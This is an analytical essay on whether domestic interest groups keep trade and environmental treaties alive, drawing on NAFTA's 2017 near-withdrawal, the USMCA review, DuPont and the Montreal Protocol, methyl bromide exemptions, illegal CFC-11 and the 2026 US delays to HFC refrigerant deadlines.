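NAFTA, which removed nearly all tariffs among the United States, Canada and Mexico starting in 1994, was heavily contested. American unions ran their largest lobbying campaign since the 1930s to oppose it. Congress approved it in 1993 as ordinary legislation, which needs only simple majorities. The vote was 234 to 200 in the House and 61 to 38 in the Senate.

Trump had campaigned against NAFTA, and in April 2017 he planned to announce a US withdrawal on his hundredth day in office. His chief strategist, Stephen Bannon, and his trade adviser, Peter Navarro, were encouraging him to do it, according to The Week's *Trump says he really wanted to 'terminate' NAFTA*. The press learned of a draft order on 26 April.

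The White House farm adviser, Ray Starling, had heard about it from his boss, the head of the National Economic Council. In AgWeb's *A Hail Mary for Trade*, Starling recalls taking Sonny Perdue, the new agriculture secretary, to the Oval Office without an appointment. They brought a map of the counties Trump had won in 2016, and Perdue circled the parts of the Midwest that would suffer most. Starling then stepped out to phone colleagues who might help. By the end, 15 to 20 people were in the room and Trump had agreed to reconsider.

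Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross also argued against withdrawal, and business executives flooded the White House with calls, according to newspaper reports collected in Farm Policy News' *Secretary Perdue Intervenes on NAFTA* (2017). Murphy (2017), then head of international affairs at the US Chamber of Commerce, lists others who spoke up, including the carmakers' association, the Business Roundtable and Senator John Cornyn of Texas. Canada and Mexico had bought $38 billion of American farm goods the year before, and wheat growers pointed out that Mexico was their largest customer. That evening Trump told the leaders of Canada and Mexico that he would renegotiate rather than withdraw.

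This comes closer than most cases to showing that domestic defenders saved an agreement. Trump wanted to leave, organised groups tried to stop him, and he changed his mind within hours. But there are other explanations. Trump publicly credited the calls from the Canadian and Mexican leaders. CP24's *Trump explains why he didn't tear up NAFTA* reports that many trade experts thought he had only wanted leverage for the coming talks, and Perdue said afterwards that the threat had sent a strong signal. The people claiming credit also had reasons to exaggerate, since Starling was telling the story around the release of a book and Murphy works for a lobbying organisation. Still, even if Trump made the threat for leverage, he had to decide whether to carry it out, and the map and the calls showed him how doing so would hurt his own voters.

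The events of that week give less support to the idea that the 1993 fight had hardened NAFTA's supporters. The farm groups talked about the sales they stood to lose, which they had built up over 23 years of open trade. They would have had the same reason to object if Congress had passed NAFTA unanimously. Access to the president also mattered a great deal, because the people who reached him in time were a cabinet secretary and a White House aide.

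### What was left of the agreement

The renegotiation began in August 2017 and produced the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in July 2020. Most goods still crossed the borders duty-free. The main loss was in NAFTA's Chapter 11, which let investors sue governments. The new agreement ended such claims between the United States and Canada and narrowed them for Mexico. Only investors with Mexican government contracts in a few industries, such as oil and gas, kept fuller rights.

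NAFTA's renegotiation is some of the best evidence for Nzelibe's thesis. Congress had fought bitterly over free trade in 1993, but Senator John Kerry later recalled that there had not been "one word of debate" on Chapter 11. The renegotiation left the free trade terms largely intact, but not Chapter 11. Comparing two parts of one agreement among the same three countries avoids some of the problems of comparing separate treaties, though the parts still differed in how much money depended on them.

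In 2018, during the USMCA talks, Trump put tariffs on steel and aluminium from Canada and Mexico on national security grounds, and both countries retaliated. The three governments lifted these tariffs in May 2019. In 2025, Trump brought back the metal tariffs and added others on cars, with some exceptions for goods that meet the USMCA's rules (Congressional Research Service, *USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about whether such tariffs break the agreement.

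The USMCA also gave the United States an easier way to let the agreement lapse. The first Trump administration had asked for a clause that would end it after five years unless the president chose to continue. The three countries settled on a 16-year term, with a joint review in the sixth year at which all of them could agree to extend it. USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review* (2026) confirms that the United States refused to extend it at that review, on 1 July 2026. The three countries must now review the agreement every year, and it will end in 2036 unless all of them agree to renew it. Trump refused the extension even though his own administration had negotiated the agreement and Congress had approved it by wide margins, 385 to 41 in the House and 89 to 10 in the Senate.

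The refusal to renew the USMCA did not change the agreement's lower tariffs or its rules on which goods qualify for them, according to *USMCA Joint Review Triggers Annual Reviews* (2026), a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig. By November, however, the United States was charging a 50% tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods, according to *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review* (Mendoza, 2026). That amount is equal to about 1% of the nearly $2 trillion in annual trade that the agreement supports, a figure from *Canada, Mexico Press Trump to Renew USMCA Trade Pact* (Percival, 2026), though the United States also has other tariffs on its neighbours. Canada and Mexico were still pressing for renewal in November.

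Export interests therefore preserved some of the agreement's benefits, though not the security it was supposed to provide. A company whose goods meet the rules still pays lower tariffs than one whose goods don't, but it can no longer assume that its industry will be spared the next tariff or that the agreement will exist in 2037.

The groups that defended NAFTA in 2017 had less reason to fight the later tariffs. A wheat grower in Kansas loses sales if Mexico taxes American wheat. A US tax on Canadian steel hurts that grower only if Canada or Mexico retaliates against farm goods, and American steelmakers gain from the tax. Carmakers that buy parts from Canada and Mexico do lose, but the exceptions for qualifying goods reduce their losses. A president who taxes imports one industry at a time can therefore split the coalition that would oppose a full withdrawal.

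The annual reviews could also weaken support for the agreement. Companies paused investment while NAFTA's future was uncertain, according to Brookings' *USMCA Forward 2026* (2026). If they do the same now, fewer will have new plants that depend on the agreement when the 2036 deadline approaches.

### Does the fight strengthen a treaty or only filter out weak ones?

Treaties that were hard to ratify might last longer even if the fight doesn't strengthen them, because treaties with weak support are less likely to survive it. Suppose governments propose 100 treaties. Fifty have strong support at home and a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, and the other fifty have weak support and a 30% chance. If all of them pass easily, about 60 will still be in force after 20 years, or 60%. If every treaty instead faces a hard fight, and 40 of the strongly supported ones and 10 of the weakly supported ones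 are ratified, about 39 of those 50 will last, or 78%.

| Invented example | Treaties ratified | In force after 20 years | Share that lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ratification | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Hard fight | 50 | 39 | 78% |

Treaties that were hard to ratify look more durable because opposition stopped most of the weak ones from being ratified, so they are never counted. The fight over ratification did not make any of the treaties stronger. The Trans-Pacific Partnership is an example of a treaty that dropped out this way. It met fierce opposition in the United States, Congress never approved it, and Trump abandoned it in January 2017, so it does not appear among ratified treaties that later broke down.

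Nzelibe treats this weeding out as one of the advantages of conflict. If a fight also strengthens the treaties that survive it, a government designing an agreement might do well to let one happen. But if fights only weed out treaties that wouldn't have lasted, a government that provokes one gains nothing and may lose the agreement.

The most relevant statistics come from McWard and Park, who studied the investment treaties of 54 developing democracies between 1975 and 2020. They used a Cox model, which estimates how much a condition raises or lowers the rate at which treaties end. They compared treaties by whether the signing government was left-wing or right-wing and whether it controlled the legislature. They reason that left-wing legislators tend to distrust these treaties because the treaties limit future regulation. A right-wing leader without a majority therefore has to win some of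 them over, and so does a left-wing leader whose own party controls the legislature.

The estimates imply that when right-wing leaders signed treaties without controlling the legislature, those treaties ended at a rate about a third lower than the ones they signed with control. For left-wing leaders, treaties signed without control ended at a rate about a third higher.

That fits the claim that opposition and durability go together, but McWard and Park explain it differently. A leader who has to satisfy sceptics at home can demand better terms from the other country, and better terms lead to fewer lawsuits and less reason to renegotiate. On this account, opposition makes a treaty last by improving its terms, even if no one becomes a committed defender of it. The study also measures who held power, not how hard anyone fought over ratification. McWard and Park expect most terminations to make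 way for a revised treaty, so a terminated treaty has not necessarily failed.

Their results are also consistent with a filter. The estimates imply that right-wing leaders signed about half as many treaties when they lacked control of the legislature, and that left-wing leaders signed about a third as many when they had control. In both cases, leaders signed fewer treaties under the conditions in which treaties lasted longer, as in the invented example.

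A hard fight can also strengthen the losing side. After NAFTA passed, Democratic opponents of trade agreements helped defeat Bill Clinton's later requests for authority to negotiate more of them, and hostility to NAFTA was still strong enough in 2016 for Trump to campaign on it. The political scientists Forrest Maltzman and Charles Shipan found that US laws that pass over more opposition are more likely to be amended later, perhaps partly because the fight strengthens the laws' opponents.

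Nzelibe's argument covers only treaties that courts or tribunals can enforce, which excludes many environmental agreements. Even if it covered them, it would not explain the American record, since no senator voted against either the Montreal Protocol or the 1992 climate convention. The Montreal Protocol has lasted nearly four decades without a ratification fight to make its supporters more committed. Any defenders it has must have come from elsewhere, most likely from the companies that made the chemicals it banned.

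## Did chemical companies keep the ozone treaty alive?

The companies that made ozone-destroying chemicals resisted regulation for about twelve years, then supported a treaty that put an end to their product. The largest, the American company DuPont, had more than half of US capacity for making chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in the mid-1970s and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to Maxwell and Briscoe's *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs do not burn and are barely toxic, so manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel aerosol sprays, blow plastic foam and clean electronics.

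DuPont is probably the best-known example of a company that came to want a rule it had opposed. Its story is good evidence that companies can help create and tighten an agreement. There is much less evidence that companies later kept a government from leaving the ozone treaty, partly because hardly any government has tried to leave.

### From resistance to support

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, predicted that CFCs would drift up into the stratosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat to health or the environment, but asked Congress to wait two or three years for that research. One of its spokesmen warned that industries tied to CFCs employed more than 200,000 Americans. The trade magazine *Aerosol Age* went further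 and suggested that Molina and Rowland were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), a history by people who worked on the treaty.

Consumers acted before the government did. Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, and in 1975 the company that made Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. The United States banned them in most aerosols in 1978. Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont and the other American producers lost about 20% of the world market as a result. The ban also left them with more plants than they needed, and CFC prices did not rise faster than inflation for over a decade. European producers, such as Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), kept selling CFCs for aerosols.

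DuPont spent about $70 million looking for CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*. Its chemists found several candidates, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were on sale. In 1980 the EPA proposed restricting other uses of CFCs, and DuPont helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to lobby against the proposal. The Reagan administration then lost interest in the issue, and new scientific reports lowered the predicted ozone loss to 2–4%. Around 1981 DuPont and ICI stopped their research on substitutes.

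In May 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs were to blame, but a hole in the ozone layer alarmed the public in a way that a gradual decline never had. EPA officials said that only an immediate 85% cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began their own assessment and found that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tested. Steed and the Alliance's director, Kevin Fay, also expected strict American regulation unless the industry acted first. That September the Alliance, followed by DuPont, announced its support for international limits. Fay was still speaking up for the US ozone programmes in 2025.

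Under a law that applied only in the United States, DuPont would have lost sales to European rivals, as it had under the aerosol ban. A treaty would bind those rivals too, and Maxwell and Briscoe found that DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage from the treaty. DuPont also wanted the transition to take 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Commission signed on 16 September 1987, required industrialised countries to halve their CFC production and consumption by 1998.

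On 15 March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont decided to stop making CFCs altogether. Its executives said that they had followed the science, and one told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial consequences that week. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already concluded in 1986 that its commercial future lay with substitutes. Both accounts could be accurate. CFCs brought in only 2% of DuPont's revenue in 1987, which would have made it easier to follow the science.

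### What DuPont stood to gain

By the mid-1980s CFCs were bulk chemicals with thin profit margins. The substitutes were harder to make and required plants costing hundreds of millions of dollars, so only a few large companies could compete. Producers expected to sell them for five to ten times the price of the most common CFCs. A team of experts that the EPA assembled in 1987 estimated that the substitutes would cost three to five times as much to make as CFCs, which then sold for $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram.

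Most customers could afford the higher price. If a refrigerator needs 200 grams of refrigerant, that amount would cost 30 cents at $1.50 a kilogram and $3 at ten times the price, which few buyers would notice. The treaty's cost was therefore spread thinly over millions of people, while a handful of producers could expect most of the new income.

Like the solvent firm that has converted its plant, DuPont depended on the treaty, because its substitute refrigerants would sell only if the treaty kept CFCs off the market. Richard Heckert, who chaired the company when it announced the phase-out, later wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". DuPont spent over $30 million on substitutes in 1988 and over $45 million in 1989. In 1991 its executives urged the EPA to speed up the phase-out, and President George H. W. Bush soon moved the American deadline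 from 2000 to the end of 1995. DuPont planned to stop making CFCs even sooner, in 1994, but the government asked it to continue for another year because 140 million American cars had air conditioners that still needed them.

In other markets, demand for DuPont's substitutes was lower than the company had hoped. Electronics manufacturers had used CFC-113, DuPont's most profitable remaining CFC, to clean circuit boards. Many of them switched to water-based cleaning or to processes that required no cleaning, and world consumption of CFC-113 fell by more than half between 1988 and 1992. European aerosol makers moved to hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than fluorinated substitutes like DuPont's. Greenpeace and a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer developed a refrigerator that used hydrocarbons, and by 1996 this technology had 90% of the German household market. Andersen and colleagues estimate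 that other fluorinated chemicals replaced ozone-destroying ones in only about 15% of uses.

Companies that found a cheaper process had no reason to go back to CFCs, even though they also had no reason to lobby for the treaty. If a government had lifted the ban in 2000, the old chemicals would have had few buyers, whether or not DuPont objected. This lack of demand probably protected the phase-out at least as well as lobbying did.

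DuPont also defended its new products against the treaty. Many of the first substitutes were hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which still destroy ozone, though far less than CFCs. Environmental groups wanted to end their use early. According to Falkner, DuPont and the French company Elf Atochem, the leading HCFC producers, got much of what they wanted in 1992, when the treaty's members allowed HCFCs in air conditioning for large buildings until 2030.

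### How the treaty gave more people a stake

The 1987 text covered only five CFCs and three fire-fighting chemicals called halons. Its cuts came in steps. Members had to review the science and technology at least every four years, and could then tighten the schedule. The first steps were easy, because companies could meet them by recycling CFCs or replacing them in aerosols. But customers could see from the schedule that supplies would shrink. A manufacturer designing an air conditioner to last twenty years had to consider whether anyone would still sell the coolant, so the treaty began to create a market for substitutes well before its deadlines.

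Expert committees brought CFC users into the treaty process. In 1988 the UN Environment Programme set up panels to advise on what was feasible, and sought experts from companies and armed forces that had already promised to give up CFCs. These experts had a professional interest in showing that substitutes worked. The solvents committee, for example, had close links with an industry group that the telecommunications companies AT&T and Nortel had formed with the EPA to share new cleaning methods. In 1990 the treaty's members agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

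The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Members could not import the controlled chemicals from non-members after one year, or products containing them after about four, as Gareau (2010) explains in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*. Non-members that followed the treaty's rules anyway were exempt. A country's membership thus kept foreign markets open to its refrigerator exporters. This mattered in poorer countries too. In Thailand, multinational companies making goods for export used 80% to 90% of the ozone-destroying solvents. The trade rules gave such companies a reason to support the treaty, but also put direct pressure on governments, so countries might have joined even without company lobbying.

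Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person. They argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to fix it. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, which began with $240 million. It pays the "agreed incremental costs" of converting, meaning what a factory spends to change over beyond what it would have spent anyway.

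The fund also pays for national ozone offices in more than 140 countries. These small government units collect data on the chemicals, license imports and exports, and train customs officers and repair technicians. Their staff's jobs depend on the treaty, and they know early if a deadline is at risk. A factory that has converted has already received its money, so the ozone offices are likely to support the treaty for longer. But they are weak supporters, because most belong to environment ministries with little power over finance or trade, and they depend on donor governments that may stop paying, as the United States has.

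### Which came first, the substitutes or the treaty?

If companies had substitutes ready before 1987, the treaty merely recorded a change already under way, and we could learn little from its long life about how to design an agreement. Sunstein takes roughly this view in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*. He writes that American industry changed its position in 1986 apparently because of "significant progress in producing safe substitutes", and that the treaty was a bargain for the United States. The EPA estimated that it would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. Even if no other country had acted, the benefits would have been $1,373 billion. On these figures, the US government had ample reason to sign regardless of what DuPont wanted.

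Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued instead that the treaty pushed industry to do things it had considered impossible two years before. The dates support his view. DuPont and ICI had abandoned their research around 1981, and DuPont revived its programme only in 1986, when it already expected regulation. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough, but the industry said only that it could develop substitutes within about five years.

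The economist Eugenie Dugoua tested the two views statistically in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua 2023). She listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and counted how often US patents and scientific articles mentioned them before and after 1987. The counts were low and fairly flat until the treaty, then climbed steeply. But patenting and publishing might have grown in the 1990s for other reasons, so she needed to estimate what would have happened without the treaty.

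She compares the CFC substitutes with hazardous air pollutants, a group of industrial chemicals such as benzene and formaldehyde that have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She picks the 28 whose patent or article counts followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987. The estimated effect is the increase for the CFC substitutes minus the increase for the comparison chemicals. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, is sound only if the two groups would have continued to follow similar trends without the treaty.

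In a second method, Dugoua treats the 14 substitutes as one molecule and compares it with a weighted mix of other chemicals that matched its record before the treaty. This produces much smaller estimates.

| Method | Extra patents a year | Increase | Extra articles a year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each substitute counted separately | 21 per substitute | almost 400% | 13 per substitute | over 500% |
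| All 14 substitutes counted as one | 84 in total | about 135% | 49 in total | about 177% |

The first method implies 294 extra patents a year across the 14 substitutes, compared with 84 for the second. Part of the gap comes from double counting, because about 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute. The lower figures are therefore safer to quote, and they still mean that patenting more than doubled.

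Dugoua finds that monthly patent applications rose gradually after the treaty was signed, and that most of those by DuPont and its rival Allied came after 1989. If companies had been hiding finished inventions, they should have rushed to patent them before a competitor did. In the weeks after the signing, however, DuPont and Allied did apply for patents that later inventors cited heavily, which suggests they had a head start on some technologies. Of the 566 companies that patented work on the substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, which is evidence against the idea that a few producers had already solved the problem.

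The study cannot isolate the effect of the treaty's signing in 1987. Its estimates also include the effects of ratification, the tighter deadlines of 1990 and 1992, and the national laws that carried them out. The increase in patents becomes statistically significant only in 1989, after the evidence against CFCs had grown stronger and DuPont had announced its phase-out. To check whether consumer pressure caused the increase, Dugoua looks at substitutes that never appeared in consumer products, and finds a similar increase. But the new evidence could also have made companies expect stricter laws even without the treaty. Patent counts measure research activity, so they can't show whether companies found substitutes that worked in practice, or who lobbied for the treaty and why.

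Even so, the study is strong evidence against the claim that companies already had substitutes ready to sell. Chemists had known about most of the molecules for decades, and one of them, HCFC-22, was already in large-scale production. But companies lacked proof that the others were safe, a cheap way to make them, and equipment that could use them. They had little reason to pay for any of this until they expected CFCs to become scarce.

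Some of that confidence came from customers. Car manufacturers jointly promised to adopt a new coolant, HFC-134a, before regulators had approved it or anyone was selling it. Andersen and colleagues say this promise persuaded chemical companies to invest long before the treaty would have required it. (HFCs don't deplete the ozone layer, although the Kigali Amendment later restricted them too.) Public commitments by large buyers can therefore make companies less likely to wait to see whether a rule will last.

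Dugoua argues that the treaty succeeded because modest binding cuts led companies to innovate, which made the next cuts cheaper and allowed governments to agree to them. Falkner gives the companies a more active part, pointing out that DuPont promised a full phase-out in 1988, before the US government committed to one. Germany's largest producer, Hoechst, made a similar promise that December, although it was responding to a parliamentary commission that had called for a 95% cut. Sometimes governments moved first and sometimes companies did, and each move made it easier for the other side to go further.

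### Methyl bromide and the strawberry growers

Methyl bromide is an ozone-destroying gas that farmers pump into soil to kill pests before planting. In 1991 the United States used about 25,000 metric tons of it, almost 40% of the world total. Growers of tomatoes in Florida and strawberries in California used about half of the US amount. The companies that made the gas had no plans to sell a replacement, and the growers feared losing sales to China and Europe.

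In 1997 the treaty's members agreed that industrialised countries would stop using methyl bromide in 2005, except for some uses such as treating goods in quarantine. They also allowed exemptions where losing the chemical would cause "a significant market disruption". The test for CFC exemptions had been much stricter, since the use had to be critical for health, safety or the functioning of society. The treaty's technical committee reported in 1998 that alternatives existed for 95% of methyl bromide uses, but the United States kept asking for large exemptions.

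At a meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, other countries refused the American request. The US delegate warned that refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that allowed the country to make progress in international bodies. Gareau describes this as a threat to leave the treaty, although the quoted warning does not mention leaving. The other countries gave way and allowed American strawberry and tomato growers almost 10,000 metric tons for 2005. In 2007 the United States still had exemptions for over 5,000 tons, while the European Union, with the next largest amount, had about 700. The amounts then shrank, and the last exemption for American strawberries covered 2016.

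The growers had everything they needed to defend the treaty, but they used it to delay the rules. Comparing them with the CFC producers is useful because the same treaty governed CFCs and methyl bromide, with the same trade rules and similar expert committees. The biggest difference was that DuPont expected to sell the replacement for CFCs, while the makers of methyl bromide did not expect to sell its replacement. Public alarm about ozone had also faded by the late 1990s, and scientists had lowered their estimate of the damage methyl bromide does.

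The exemptions may also have helped keep the United States in the treaty. If the American warning was serious, the treaty survived 2003 because its members let one country fall behind schedule, and no group of American companies had to defend it. The exemptions also let strawberry growers use methyl bromide for about eleven more years.

### Illegal CFC-11 in China

Under the treaty, all countries had to stop producing CFCs for ordinary uses by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make insulating foam, had risen by about 25% since 2012. The increase, roughly 13,000 tonnes a year, almost certainly meant that someone was making the chemical again.

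Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, said that 18 Chinese companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11 in foam. The chemical was cheaper than the legal alternative and worked well. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government stepped up inspections, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen to roughly their earlier level.

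The Multilateral Fund had agreed in 1999 to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants. China also had an ozone office and companies making legal substitutes, which lost sales to illegal CFCs. These companies would have gained from stricter enforcement, but they neither stopped the illegal trade nor exposed it. Scientists exposed it by sampling the air. The foam industry included many small firms, and a firm could save money by breaking the rule while its competitors obeyed it. A ban increases this temptation if the old chemical remains cheaper and easy to make, because each company that complies leaves more of the market to those that don't.

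China never tried to leave the treaty, and its government acted once other countries could see the problem. The episode therefore fits Dai's argument about information better than the idea that investment creates loyalty. However, the monitoring stations could not locate the source of much of the increase.

### Why the treaty lasted

Having few producers makes an industry more effective politically, but it doesn't determine which side the industry takes. Only a few large companies made CFCs, which helped them fight regulation in 1975 and later helped them act together once they had changed their minds. Methyl bromide also had only a handful of producers, and they never changed sides.

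DuPont changed sides when the ozone hole had made the danger visible, American regulation looked likely, and the company believed it could make money from substitutes if its rivals faced the same limits. Profits alone cannot explain the decision, because DuPont had known about possible substitutes for years and had shelved them. The science and public alarm made the threat of regulation credible, which made the substitutes commercially viable.

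The strongest rival explanation for the treaty's survival is that the phase-out cost little. According to the EPA's figures, the United States would have gained from controlling CFCs even if no other country did, so a government acting only in the national interest had no reason to leave. Dugoua's findings weaken this explanation, because the cost was low partly as a result of the treaty, which led companies to look for cheaper methods. But they don't rule it out, because a country that already has those methods gains little by leaving, even if nobody lobbies it to stay.

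In the mid-1990s some members of Congress held hearings to attack the science of ozone loss and introduced bills to weaken or abolish the American controls. Most of this campaign had faded by 1996. By then DuPont and its competitors had plants making substitutes that would have lost sales to cheap CFCs, so they had a strong reason to oppose repeal. But Gareau does not credit them with defeating the bills, and the scientific evidence was very strong by then. The timing also favoured the treaty, because the Congress in which these bills appeared took office in January 1995, when much of the industry had already paid to convert and American production of CFCs was due to end within a year.

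## Are manufacturers protecting the limits on HFC refrigerants?

HFCs replaced CFCs in many refrigerators and air conditioners after the EPA approved them as substitutes in the 1990s and early 2000s. Weight for weight, HFCs warm the climate roughly 150 to 8,000 times as much as carbon dioxide, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hydrofluorocarbon Phasedown* (2021). HFC emissions rose sharply in the 2000s as people bought more cooling equipment. In *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking*, the political scientist Barry Rabe estimates that these emissions offset about a tenth of the Montreal Protocol's climate benefit.

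In October 2016 the treaty's members met in Kigali, Rwanda, and agreed to cut HFCs as well. Under the Kigali Amendment, developed countries began cutting in 2019 and must reach an 85% cut by the mid-2030s. Most poorer countries had to stop increasing their use in 2024, and a few have until 2028. Both groups of poorer countries make their deepest cuts in the 2040s. From 2033, members will restrict HFC trade with countries that have not ratified the amendment. By April 2026, 163 countries and the European Union had ratified it.

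American manufacturers helped bring the limits on HFCs into US law and then spent heavily to meet them. Since January 2025 they have faced a government that wants looser climate rules, so the limits are a test of how much such companies can protect.

### How industry backing led to the AIM Act

The Obama administration first tried to restrict HFCs under the Clean Air Act. Two companies sued, and in August 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the section the EPA had relied on did not allow it to make companies replace chemicals that do not deplete the ozone layer. Thirteen states adopted their own HFC laws between 2018 and 2020. Companies selling refrigerators nationwide had to follow a growing number of different rules, which made a single federal law more attractive to them.

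Two American companies, Honeywell and the DuPont spin-off Chemours, had also developed refrigerants called hydrofluoroolefins (HFOs), which neither destroy ozone nor warm the climate much. Like DuPont's CFC substitutes, HFOs would sell better if the law made the older chemicals scarce. The US Chamber of Commerce and the American Chemistry Council supported both a federal law and the Kigali Amendment. The industry's factories were spread across many states, which helped win over legislators from both parties.

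Congress passed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act in December 2020, and Donald Trump signed it. His signature is weak evidence that he wanted HFC limits, because the Act was part of a huge bill that also funded the government and pandemic relief. The Senate's vote on the Kigali Amendment in September 2022 is better evidence of support. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Hydrofluorocarbons and the Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* records that senators approved the amendment 69 to 27, five votes more than it needed.

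The AIM Act caps the total supply of HFCs. Each year the EPA gives producers and importers allowances that they can trade among themselves, largely based on their past market share. The cap fell to 60% of its historical baseline in 2024 and will fall to 30% in 2029 and 15% in 2036. The Act also directs the EPA to regulate leaks and the recovery of used refrigerant.

A separate provision allows, but does not require, the EPA to restrict HFCs in particular kinds of equipment. Companies and others petitioned the agency to use this power, and in October 2023 it set limits for more than 40 product categories. The limits are based on a refrigerant's global warming potential, which measures how much it warms the climate compared with the same weight of carbon dioxide. New supermarket refrigeration systems, for example, would have to use refrigerants with a potential below 150 or 300, depending on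 the system.

### The 2026 delays

In March 2025 the EPA announced it would reconsider the equipment limits. A month later the Chamber and four other trade associations sent the agency's new head, Lee Zeldin, a letter titled *Industry Support for the AIM Act* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2025). The other signatories were the National Association of Manufacturers, the American Chemistry Council, the Air-Conditioning, Heating, and Refrigeration Institute (AHRI) and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, which is the new name of the CFC alliance that DuPont helped set up in 1980.

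In their letter, the associations credited the AIM Act with supporting more than $132 billion in output, over half a million jobs, $68 billion of GDP, $38 billion in labour income and about $15 billion in taxes. These figures seem to describe the size of the whole industry, which had an output of $144.4 billion in 2021 according to a later court brief by two other trade groups. Americans would still buy air conditioners if Congress repealed the Act, so most of that output does not depend on it. The letter's more relevant argument is that member companies had already paid for much of the conversion, and that a reversal would make them pay for some things twice and expose them to cheaper imports.

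The associations asked Zeldin to keep carrying out the Act, but they also endorsed the administration's deregulation and did not mention the 2023 deadlines. In October 2025 the EPA proposed to delay several of those deadlines. AHRI and the Alliance objected, but Trump announced the final rule on 21 May 2026 at a White House ceremony with executives from Kroger, Piggly Wiggly and other grocery chains. *EPA Finalizes Changes to "Technology Transitions" Provisions of the AIM Act* (Leopold, Aber and Pilchen, 2026) lists the new dates.

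| Equipment | Old deadline | New deadline | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermarket systems | January 2027 | January 2032 | 5 years |
| Remote condensing units, used in smaller food shops | January 2026 | January 2032 | 6 years |
| Cold storage warehouses | January 2026 | January 2032 | 6 years |
| Some cooling equipment for making computer chips | January 2026 or 2028 | January 2030 | 2 to 4 years |
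| Laboratory centrifuges and shakers | January 2026 | January 2028 | 2 years |
| Installing home and small commercial air conditioners made or imported before 2025 | January 2026 | None | Indefinite |

Until 2032, new food shop systems can use refrigerants with a warming potential of up to 1,400, and new warehouse systems up to 700. The stricter limits of 150 or 300 apply after that. This delay may raise prices because the EPA did not change the cap on total supply. The cap counts stronger greenhouse gases more heavily, so a kilogram of refrigerant at 1,400 uses about nine times as much of it as a kilogram at 150. Shops will therefore want more of the old refrigerants just as the cap halves in 2029. The EPA's analysis projects that the delays will make US refrigerant prices 12% to 24% higher by 2029, according to PHCC (2026), an association of plumbing, heating and cooling contractors.

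Trump said the change would save Americans more than $2 billion a year. The rule, EPA's *Phasedown of Hydrofluorocarbons* (2026), estimates savings of $976 million from 2026 to 2050, or $56 million a year, which is about 16 cents a year for each American. The EPA listed manufacturers' lost investment and the effect on HFC prices as costs but did not estimate either. Zeldin attributed $800 million of the savings to supermarkets, so most of the benefit goes first to a single, well-organised industry. The EPA expects supermarkets to pass nearly all of it on to shoppers.

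The administration had an electoral reason to side with the grocers. E&E News's *Trump punts climate rule in hopes of lowering food prices* points out that food prices had risen 3.2% in a year, Trump's ratings on the economy were falling, and congressional elections were due in November. The contractors replied that the supermarket and warehouse limits could not have caused those price rises, because the limits had not taken effect when the EPA proposed to delay them. The limits also applied only to new equipment, so no shop had to replace a working system.

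Some loosening might have happened under a different president. Joe Biden's EPA had already given installers of older air conditioners an extra year, and in June 2024 it agreed to reconsider parts of the 2023 rule after companies petitioned.

### Why the companies disagreed

Manufacturers that had prepared to sell new equipment to food shops had the most to lose. Hillphoenix, which makes grocery refrigeration that runs on carbon dioxide, told the EPA that it had tripled the workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original deadlines. Lennox, which makes refrigeration and air-conditioning equipment, had millions of dollars tied up in raw materials. Its orders dipped in the last quarter of 2025, after the EPA signalled a delay but before any deadline moved, according to *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* (Chemnick, 2026).

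John Hurst, who runs the Alliance, complained that the EPA was rewarding companies that had not invested. Those companies included foreign manufacturers, particularly Chinese ones, which have more time to comply with the Kigali Amendment and can now sell their older models to American shops for longer. They can charge less because they have no conversion to pay for.

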